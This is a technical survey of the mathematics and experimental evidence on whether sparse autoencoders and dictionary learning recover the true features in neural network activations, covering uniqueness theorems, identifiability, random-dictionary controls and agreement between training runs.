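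We link each atom to the competing directions that rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K atoms links to at least as many directions as it has atoms, because independent atoms cannot be built from fewer directions. Any group of up to K atoms links to at most 2K − 1 directions in total.

Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that each atom can be matched to a different direction if every group of atoms is linked to at least as many directions as it has atoms. If some group fails this test, the smallest such group must contain more than 2K atoms. Since every smaller group passes, Peng and colleagues can join the atoms in this smallest failing group into a tree in which neighbouring atoms share a direction and each connection uses a different direction.

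The tree contains a connected piece with 2K + 1 atoms and 2K connections. Its atoms can be coloured black and white so that every connection joins a black atom to a white one. One colour has at most K atoms, but these atoms touch all 2K connections and so have links to at least 2K directions, which contradicts the limit of 2K − 1. Therefore no group can fail, so every atom has its own partner and the competing dictionary has at least M directions. The researchers also published a version of the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

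Removing many atoms at once costs even more. For almost every choice of directions in a layer with d dimensions, an exact dictionary with M′ features, where M′ is greater than d, needs at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

active features on some input. With a million atoms in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary of 900,000 features would need at least 309 active, however small K is. The reason is a count of adjustable numbers. Choosing M directions takes M(d − 1) numbers. A smaller dictionary has only M′(d − 1) numbers for its own directions, plus K′ − 1 for the mixture that rebuilds each atom, where K′ is its number of active features. If that total is too small, the dictionary can rebuild only a negligible share of all possible sets of atoms. Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang (2014), in *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning*, had proved a related result using the mathematics of rigid structures.

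### Dictionaries that are too small

Real dictionaries are approximate and probably have far fewer than M features. The recovery principle, the second main result of the atomic theory, applies to dictionaries with m < M features whose mean squared reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for their size. Under certain conditions, such a dictionary contains close matches for the most common atoms.

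Let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary recovers every atom with

p ≥ C × T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that one dictionary feature points in almost the same direction as the atom and fires on almost the same inputs. The proof assumes that the dictionary uses the correct K and that exactly K atoms are active on every input. Whenever one atom is active, any other must have at least some fixed chance of being absent. The strengths must also spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of clustering at a few values.

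A dictionary that keeps the m most common atoms and drops the rest has an average squared error of at most K × T(m), so a nearly optimal dictionary must also have a small error. If an atom is common compared with this error, the nearly optimal dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations containing it. Accurately reconstructing one whole combination requires K dictionary directions that span almost the same subspace as its K atoms. The subspaces for different combinations intersect near the atom they share, like the planes that met along a1.

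The same reasoning explains why a small dictionary contains ordinary concepts rather than new ones for frequent combinations. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves them a word on most days, but to describe a tree in a forest they need both "sidewalktree" and a word for the absence of a sidewalk. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the vocabulary is no larger and the tree in the forest takes only one word.

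The theorem guarantees only a small number of atoms. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, that number grows only as √m, so making the dictionary 32 times as wide guarantees about 5.7 times as many atoms. The constant C is a bigger problem, because the proof's value for it exceeds 10^300 with ten active features and γ = 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a dictionary of practical size unless the atoms it leaves out almost never occur.

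Simulations suggest that the true limits are much less severe. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial activations with 512 dimensions and 4,096 known atoms, eight of them active at a time. The autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the bound guarantees. In one setting, 94% to 96% of the features in a smaller dictionary had a match in every larger one. The principle predicts that features will also persist in larger dictionaries for real models, and that dictionaries trained on different data will share features. The researchers' measurements on two text-embedding models largely agree with these predictions.

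### Parents and children

Hierarchies break the assumption that any atom can be absent when another is present. A text about a cat is always about a pet, so "cat" never occurs without "pet". Suppose that the network represents "pet", "cat" and "dog" along three perpendicular directions and that every active strength is 1. The best dictionary for these texts depends on how many features it has:

| Features | Directions, apart from scale | Fires on both cats and dogs | Active features | Squared error |
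|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | none | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | "pet" | 2 | 0 |

The broad feature exists in the smallest dictionary, disappears in the next and can return in the largest. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions "molecules" and use them to explain feature splitting. On this account, a lost general feature should return once the dictionary is wide enough and is allowed enough active features.

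However, the two-feature dictionary in the table is exact, and it is smaller and sparser than the three-feature one, so these activations give no reason to prefer the atoms. The theorem on hierarchies avoids this problem by assuming that parent and child strengths vary separately. If some texts are strongly about pets and only slightly about cats, a fixed mixture of "pet" and "cat" cannot reconstruct every text's activations. The assumption fails for properties that are either present or absent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

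When the assumption does hold, Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary recovers when the parent and each child are active, for sufficiently common families. It need not recover the child's direction, because for any λ ≥ 0

z1a1 + z2a2 = (z1 + λz2)a1 + z2(a2 − λa1)

If a1 is "pet" and a2 is "cat", both sides have the same active features on every input, but the right-hand side has a different direction for "cat". This matters for steering because adding a2 − λa1 to an activation adds "cat" and also removes some of "pet".

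### If features are not sparse, linear or straight

Without sparsity, almost any set of directions can fit the data, just as z1 and z2 could become z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 in the earlier example. Even with a moderate number of active features, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may not find the true directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that these directions minimise the autoencoder's loss in the limit where nearly every input has at most one active feature, if the dictionary is wide enough and no two directions have a positive overlap. With more active features, some can shrink or vanish from the reconstruction, so this kind of autoencoder can miss a dictionary that the activations uniquely determine.

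Other training methods may do better. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) examines whether features are identifiable when they outnumber the dimensions, and proves that an algorithm called Bias Adaptation recovers all of them if the data follow the paper's statistical model. Both results rely on assumptions about the data, so neither guarantees recovery from a real model's activations.

If the network doesn't represent its features as a sum of directions, the postulate is false and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. Training an autoencoder would still produce a dictionary, and a large enough dictionary could reconstruct the activations. This is why Garfinkle and Hillar need an upper limit on the dictionary's size.

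Curved representations are a harder test because they can look sparse. Suppose a layer represents the time of year as a point on a circle around the origin. No finite dictionary can satisfy the postulate exactly, because one set of directions would have to cover a whole arc, and the same set would describe the opposite arc with negative strengths, which violates the postulate.

A dictionary can still approximate the circle. With 12 evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the largest error is 26% of the radius, and with 24 it is 13%. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the largest error unchanged, so wider dictionaries would keep dividing the circle into smaller pieces without reaching a final set of atoms.

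Peng and colleagues respond that a ring can also come from ordinary features whose activity overlaps. They took the embeddings of all 366 dates of the year and kept only the strengths of twelve month-related dictionary features. Plotting these strengths along their main directions of variation produced a ring, without using the features' directions in the embedding space. They found similar structure in 374 colours with eight features. However, they picked the features by inspection, and an autoencoder could produce the same pattern by dividing a genuine circle into segments. The result shows that rings are compatible with ordinary features, but it doesn't settle whether the model represents a date as a mixture of months or as an angle.

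### Unique features need not be understandable or used

The uniqueness theorems do not depend on what the features mean. If a layer uses a single direction for language, with strength 1 for French and 2 for German, the unique dictionary has one feature for both languages and no separate direction for either. The theorems would also apply if each atom responded to an arbitrary list of unrelated texts, provided the atoms were sparse and varied enough.

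Peng and colleagues suggest that people may be able to understand atoms because they also describe the world with sparse combinations of concepts. They point to words such as "red", "river" and "to drink", which have equivalents in essentially all languages. This hypothesis about why models and people might share concepts needs evidence beyond the mathematics.

The theorems also leave out the rest of the network, so a unique atom may have no effect on the output, like the probe's direction in Jiang's example. Networks can carry readable information that nobody trained them to compute. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in suitable random networks with one layer, a linear readout can determine for every pair of input features whether both are present, although no later computation depends on the result.

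## Whether gradient descent produces representations that meet the conditions

The uniqueness theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. For them to apply to a real model, gradient descent on the network's own task has to produce activations of this form, and gradient descent on the autoencoder then has to find the directions.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that inputs x come from independent latent variables z through an unknown invertible function g, so that x = g(z). Recovering z from examples of x alone is called nonlinear independent component analysis, or nonlinear ICA. This is possible under mild assumptions if g is linear, but impossible for a general g. As *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) recounts, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that infinitely many sets of independent variables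 fit the same data, with no simple relation between the sets.

An example with two latents shows why. Let z1 and z2 be independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Replace each value with the number at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair clockwise by 45 degrees, and turn the results back into percentiles. The point (0.5, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), then (0.71, 0.71) and finally (0.76, 0.76). Each new variable depends on both z1 and z2. But rotating two independent standard normal variables leaves them independent and standard normal, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, and someone who has only the inputs can't tell which pair produced them.

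Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can separate the true latents from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Without labels, they also could not identify which models in their experiments separated the latents well. Better separation did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

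Extra information can remove the ambiguity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) assumes that the latents depend on an additional observed variable and are independent once its value is known. This variable can be a class label, much as in Zheng and colleagues' theorem. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead restricts the mixing function g and needs no labels. Classifiers and language models train on labels or next tokens as well as inputs, so the impossibility result does not rule out that they learn the true latents.

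### What the best classifier represents

Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask in *Complete or Sparse* what a classifier's activations look like if training succeeds completely. An unknown invertible function again generates the input from n latents. Each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the latents, and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. The network maps the input to an m-dimensional activation h(z) and computes its own class scores as weighted sums of the components of h(z). The number of independent directions in latent space that affect the class probabilities is n′.

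If m is at least n′, the network has room to reproduce the true probabilities exactly, so the best network does. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities must then be the same in the network as in reality:

(u1 − u2)·h(z) = (w1 − w2)·z

Here w1 and w2 are the true weights of the two classes, and u1 and u2 are the network's weights. Every pair of classes gives one such equation. Together, these equations imply that the part of h(z) that affects the output is a linear function of the latents. Spare dimensions can contain anything, because they don't affect the loss.

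For example, suppose there are two latents, z1 and z2, and three classes with true scores 0, z1 and z2. A network with two neurons, h1 and h2, might compute its scores as 0, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. To match the true probabilities, it needs h1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and h2 = (z1 − z2)/2. The network has then undone the function that turned the latents into inputs, however complicated that function was, and its neurons are just linear mixtures of the latents. Both neurons are polysemantic because each depends on both latents, but each latent still has its own direction.

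Much of this linearity comes from how the theorem defines latents. If the true scores depended on z1² instead of z1, the same argument would make the activation linear in z1². The theorem also covers only the layer from which the network computes its output scores, usually the last one, but researchers often train dictionaries on layers halfway through the model.

Zhou and Klindt prove that when m is smaller than n′, the best activation is generally not linear in the latents. A linear encoder with too few dimensions maps a whole line of latent combinations to zero, so the network predicts equal probabilities for all classes along that line, even though the true probabilities vary. If the network were still optimal, no small local change to the activation could reduce the loss, which is possible only if every class has the same output weights. But such a network would always predict equal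 probabilities, and even another linear encoder would do better.

This result matters for language models because their classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and n′ can be almost as large as the number of classes. A model with 100,000 tokens and activations of a few thousand dimensions could easily have m below n′. However, the proof assumes that the latents vary over a whole region of latent space. If only a few latents can be nonzero at once, their combinations never fill such a region, so the theorem does not show that a narrow layer must distort sparse features.

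### Sparse latents in a narrow layer

Zhou and Klindt's third result combines a linear representation with sparsity. Suppose the labels depend on the n latents only through n′ weighted sums, with n′ smaller than n. If at most k latents are active at once and the spark of the matrix of these sums is greater than 2k, the best classifier's activations contain enough information to recover every latent. The network may mix the n′ sums, but the mixing is reversible, so different sparse codes still produce different activations.

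The classifier in this theorem has at least n′ dimensions, which is enough for its task, so the compression comes from the task itself. Superposition usually refers to a network that needs more features than it has dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem guarantees unique strengths only once the directions are known, and finding the directions also requires enough variety in which latents occur together.

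In the test of this theorem, 16 latents determined the probabilities of 64 classes through eight sums. As training brought the predicted probabilities close to the true ones, the learned sums converged on the right eight-dimensional space. Given the learned directions, a sparse decoder recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. A linear decoder reached an R² of only about 0.5, as expected when recovering 16 latents from eight dimensions. Dictionary learning, which also had to find the directions, produced features whose average correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 when one was active and clearly lower with two or three. The encoder was linear by construction and received the latents themselves, so the test supports the recovery step but not the claim that training makes a nonlinear network linear in its latents.

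Another experiment supports that claim. Zhou and Klindt passed five latents through a fixed nonlinear network to produce inputs, then trained a second network to sort those inputs into 100 classes. A linear function of the second network's five-dimensional activation recovered the latents with an R² close to 1. In a third experiment, with eight effective dimensions, they compared linear and nonlinear encoders at widths from two to ten. Below eight dimensions, the nonlinear encoders matched the class probabilities better. At eight or more, both kinds matched them almost exactly.

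### Evidence from real networks

Nobody knows the true latents behind photographs or text, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If two networks both separate the same latents, a neuron in one that responds to a single clear concept should have a close counterpart in the other. They gave each neuron an automated interpretability score and found its highest correlation with any neuron in the other network. The two measures were positively related for all 12 ordered pairs of four image networks, and more weakly for three small language models tested on single words. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between the measures were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31).

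The test is weak evidence that the networks found true latents, because networks trained on similar data could share their clearest neurons for other reasons, and because the test did not check the theorems' conditions, including those on width and sparsity.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested for linearity more directly. They added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the activation for a picture of both. The sum resembled the combined activation more than the separate activations resembled each other, and photographs of a dog, a cat and both together gave a similar result. Over ten examples, the effect was highly significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The network therefore makes combinations of objects more nearly additive than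 they are in the image. Ten pairs of objects can't show how far this extends to other features, or how many objects an image can contain before the approximation fails.

### Next-token prediction and the probability of concepts

Language models learn to predict tokens, and the tokens do not come with labels for concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that hidden concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that the activation f(x) from which the model predicts the next token is then approximately

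f(x) ≈ A[log p(z1|x); log p(z2|x); ...] + b

Each p(z|x) gives the probability of each possible value of one concept, given the text. If a text is in French with probability 0.99, the contribution along the direction for "French" is log 0.99, or about −0.01, compared with about −4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

The theorem has three main conditions. First, the output weights of enough different tokens must point in independent directions, which Liu and colleagues consider easy to satisfy. Second, the text must almost determine the concepts. Third, different next tokens must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, and the difference must shrink as the text becomes more informative. Liu and colleagues argue that each token concerns only a few concepts. But "bonjour" as the next token makes French very likely and "hello" makes it unlikely, so the third condition seems to fail for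 such pairs.

If the formula does hold, activations are linear in the log-probabilities, but the log-probabilities are not sparse. A concept that is certainly present contributes almost nothing, while the many absent ones contribute large negative numbers of different sizes. For example, a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6 and one of 0.0001 gives −9.2. The uniqueness theorems require most strengths to be exactly zero, so Liu and colleagues apply their sparsity penalty to approximate probabilities rather than log-probabilities. Without a restriction like this, many different sets of components would fit the same activations.

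They trained this kind of dictionary on 200 million tokens of text for five models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. They also trained linear classifiers on texts that differ in a single concept, and measured how well the best-matching dictionary feature correlated with each classifier's output. The best version of their method reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. Some of this gap may arise because the classifiers are linear functions of the activation and so are the new features, apart from a normalisation step, whereas a sparse autoencoder sets most of its feature strengths to zero. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new features often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, they scored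 higher in nearly every comparison.

### What the best autoencoder recovers

Even if a network's activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, an autoencoder that has found the right directions may still fail to recover the strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, which proved recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, gives an example with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart: (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). With strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the activation is (0.17, 0.3). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each of the three directions and gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, only the first feature remains, with less than half its true strength.

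Two problems contribute to this failure. The first is that the three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation, and no decoder could distinguish the two cases. A decoder that searched for a sparse code would at least find 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The second problem is that the autoencoder's simple encoder doesn't find this solution, so it would fail even if only two features had been active. If only one feature is active, the other two weighted sums are negative and the encoder returns the right strength.

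The proof for extreme sparsity requires that no two feature directions overlap positively. At most 2d directions can satisfy this in d dimensions, so the theorem does not apply to a layer with many more features than dimensions. The analysis also has the weakness of scoring autoencoders only by their reconstruction error. Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, a dictionary with two features per axis, one for each direction, reconstructs every activation perfectly, whatever the true features are. Low error therefore identifies the true features only if the autoencoder must also keep few features active.

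To address this, the researchers gave more weight to errors on activation entries that seemed less polysemantic. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, this raised the average label score across 12 layers by 3.8 percentage points. The features became easier to describe, but because the model's true features are unknown, we can't tell from the scores whether the autoencoder recovered more of them.

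### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Because the true features of a real model are unknown, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker standard that researchers can test. Under this standard, an autoencoder is identifiable if separate training runs on the same data give nearly the same feature directions and strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. If two runs disagree, at least one of them has not found the network's own features, though two runs could agree and both be wrong about what the network uses.

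Two autoencoders can learn the same feature directions and still assign them different strengths. Consider a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and at most two active features. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Two autoencoders with this dictionary can therefore both reconstruct the activation perfectly without sharing any active features. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist for any number of active features from two up to the layer's width. Their proof constructs a dictionary specifically to have this problem, so it doesn't show that trained dictionaries have it.

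The restricted isometry property would prevent very different sparse codes from producing nearly the same activation, but nobody can check every combination of features in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that checks only combinations that occur. For any two inputs, let S be the set of features active on at least one of them. The approximate version requires the same inequality, but only for lists of feature strengths that are zero outside S. S has to cover two inputs because the difference between their codes can involve the features of both, which is also why the spark has to exceed 2k.

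Under this condition, Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders with small enough reconstruction errors have nearly the same directions and strengths. Each feature must also be the only one shared by some pair of observed feature sets, and the strengths within each set must vary enough. The proof resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's. It matches the subspaces that the two dictionaries use for the same inputs, then finds each direction where two subspaces intersect. While writing the proof in Lean with an AI model's help, the researchers discovered that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and replaced it. The Lean proof covers the matching argument but assumes that the strengths vary enough.

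The theorem requires far more accurate reconstructions than real dictionaries achieve. With 40 active features, it allows an error of at most about 0.7% of the longest activation's length, even if the active features are exactly perpendicular. In the trained dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the typical error was about 40% of an activation's length.

### Measuring trained dictionaries

Nelson and colleagues measure how well a dictionary meets the condition by taking the features that the encoder ranks highest on an input, twice as many as can be active at once. They add up each feature's squared overlaps with the others in this set, then average these sums. The score is 0 for perpendicular directions, about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, and 1.32 for the four directions in the example above.

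The score is an average, but the condition concerns the worst case, so a low score does not prove that the condition holds. If two of 80 directions are identical and all other pairs are perpendicular, the score is only 0.025, yet it is impossible to tell apart the strengths of the two features that share a direction.

The researchers compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with three variants, each adding one change to the previous version. The first variant allows negative strengths, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. The second adds the overlap score to the loss. The third replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from two runs. Shared features is the number of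 features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Squared error | Overlap score | Dictionary similarity | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

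With TopK, two runs shared about 23 of the 40 active features on a typical input. Allowing negative strengths raised this to about 31. The overlap penalty brought the score close to that of random directions but made the autoencoder's codes less consistent. Nelson and colleagues also ran a separate sparse-coding algorithm on the finished dictionaries, and the penalty raised that algorithm's shared features from 0.398 to 0.472. In DINOv2, an image model, the penalty made both methods' codes more consistent, raising the autoencoder's shared features from 0.524 to 0.585. A better-conditioned dictionary therefore makes consistent codes easier to find, but the autoencoder's encoder does not always find them.

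Artificial data with known directions show the encoder's part in this more clearly. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative strengths, the dictionaries from two runs had a similarity of 0.935, but the measure of shared features was only 0.487. With the same dictionaries, the separate algorithm raised that measure to 0.914. The dictionary therefore largely determined the codes, but the simple encoder could not compute them, which made them unstable. The five-step encoder raised the measure to 0.997 and cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. The artificial strengths were as often negative as positive, which favours the variants that allow negative strengths. On real activations, allowing negative strengths alone made the reconstructions slightly worse.

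### Reaching the optimum

The theorems about networks describe the best possible classifier or language model, and the theorems about dictionaries assume an optimal or very accurate autoencoder. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find either. In small experiments with a known optimum, researchers can count how many training runs reach it.

Zhou and Klindt provide such a case with a theorem about single neurons. It applies when a network has exactly as many neurons as latents, when neither activations nor latents can be negative, and when the latents follow a particular distribution within each class. Under these conditions, among the best classifiers with a given within-class variance, the one with the smallest average squared activation has one neuron per latent. Squaring the activation of a neuron that mixes two latents, a·z1 + b·z2, produces the extra term 2ab·z1·z2, which is never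 negative, so mixing can only increase the average.

In the experiment with five latents, the activations became almost perfectly linear in the latents in every run, but the latents separated into individual neurons much more slowly. The table shows how many of ten runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between latents and neurons within a million updates. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, stands in for the theorem's bias toward small activations.

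| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

Without weight decay, mixed neurons can classify just as well as separate ones, so the seven failures don't mean that training missed the best classifier. The three failures with weak weight decay are stronger evidence that training can fall short, because weight decay favoured separate neurons and a million updates still didn't produce them. Networks sometimes did better than the theorem promises. With the strongest weight decay, neurons that could take negative values still reached a correlation of 0.968. Other violations of the theorem's conditions had large effects. For example, the correlation fell to 0.049 when the researchers randomly flipped the sign of half the latents' values.

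Less is known about how autoencoders reach their optimum. Experiments in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) suggested that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the squared reconstruction error under suitable conditions, so an autoencoder that starts nearby would stay there. The paper left open whether gradient descent reaches it from a random start.

On artificial data, the five-step encoder gave almost identical results in every run. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four variants, but its runs agreed least with one another. Nelson and colleagues mainly suspect that the optimisation caused this disagreement, since the encoder is clearly able to compute accurate codes. They also consider that 4,096 features may be too few for these activations, in which case separate runs could reach equally good solutions by keeping different features. Longer or better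 training would help with the first problem, but the second would require a larger dictionary.

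## What trained dictionaries recover and how far they agree

Researchers can only test indirectly whether a trained dictionary has found a language model's true features. They train autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, compare trained dictionaries with partly random ones, and check whether separate training runs find the same features.

### Artificial activations with known features

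Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave every autoencoder the correct number of dictionary features and the correct sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any dictionary direction was above 0.8.

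When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did about as badly, although all three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

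TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the activations contained enough information to identify the directions. The other three types had the right size and sparsity but failed because of how they were set up to learn. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because it strictly limits how many features can be active on each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

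The test is harsh in one respect, because its features interfere heavily with each other. When 20 random directions are active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, a linear reading of any one feature has a typical error of 0.44 from this interference. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the typical error would be 0.26.

In another respect, the test is easier than real data, because its features are independent while real features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran the same autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. The average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. For the other types of autoencoder, it was between 0.31 and 0.50.

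### Dictionaries held near random values

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with three kinds of partly random ones on real activations. In the first, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or above. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change a feature's direction and firing threshold but not the pattern it responds to.

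The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The classification test measures how well a single dictionary feature detects a concept, such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some feature strengths for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan. Its score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak in Paris.

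| Dictionary | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features in the near-random dictionary also predicted where the features fired almost as well as those for the trained dictionary, with 88% accuracy compared with 90%. High scores on these tests are therefore not good evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

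Ordinary training may also depend heavily on the random initialization. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU dictionary explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had moved little.

Shi and colleagues point out that the controls still train all the unfrozen parts. A feature's label and its value as a classifier depend on where it fires, which the encoder determines. A dictionary with random directions and a trained encoder can therefore do well on both tests. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

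The directions in the near-random dictionary could also turn considerably from where they started. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start. However, this turning doesn't explain most of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, the variance explained fell to 0.69, but the classification score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

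No single control matched the trained dictionary on every test. Across three layers in two models, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test is informative only at the layer in the table. At the other two, trained and control dictionaries both scored about 0.5, the same as an edit with no effect would score. They cite a different causal test, by Makelov and colleagues, in which a dictionary with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

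Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, and recommended that researchers stop using two of its scores. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary made of true features, with exactly the right strengths, ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one of these scores. Chanin also found the remaining scores noisy, so a small difference between two dictionaries' scores may not show that one is better.

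### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing.

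In many settings, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Label scores then fell almost to chance, so the labelling procedure doesn't find patterns in every input.

A network with random weights still preserves some structure in the text. For example, the word "bank" enters the network as the same vector each time, so the activations it produces are similar and a dictionary can give the word its own feature. The results of Heap and colleagues fit this explanation. Features of random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, while features of trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects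 something the network learned, but features of trained networks can still differ from those of random ones in ways the score doesn't capture.

In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. The participant was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data as well as, or instead of, features of the model.

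Tests with objective answers can separate trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a network that had learned from records of chess games, and measured how well single features identified facts about the board. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.48 for the trained network and 0.11 for a random one. For reconstructing the board from several features together, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because many concepts in language are rare and tied to particular words, so a random network can pass them on as sparse features. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

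### Runs that differ only in their random seed

If autoencoders found a model's true features, separate training runs should produce the same dictionary in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

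For each pair of runs, Paulo and Belrose matched every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the feature directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

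Two training runs shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any other run.

Some unmatched features were understandable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Shared features had better labels on average, but a single run can miss an understandable feature that another run finds.

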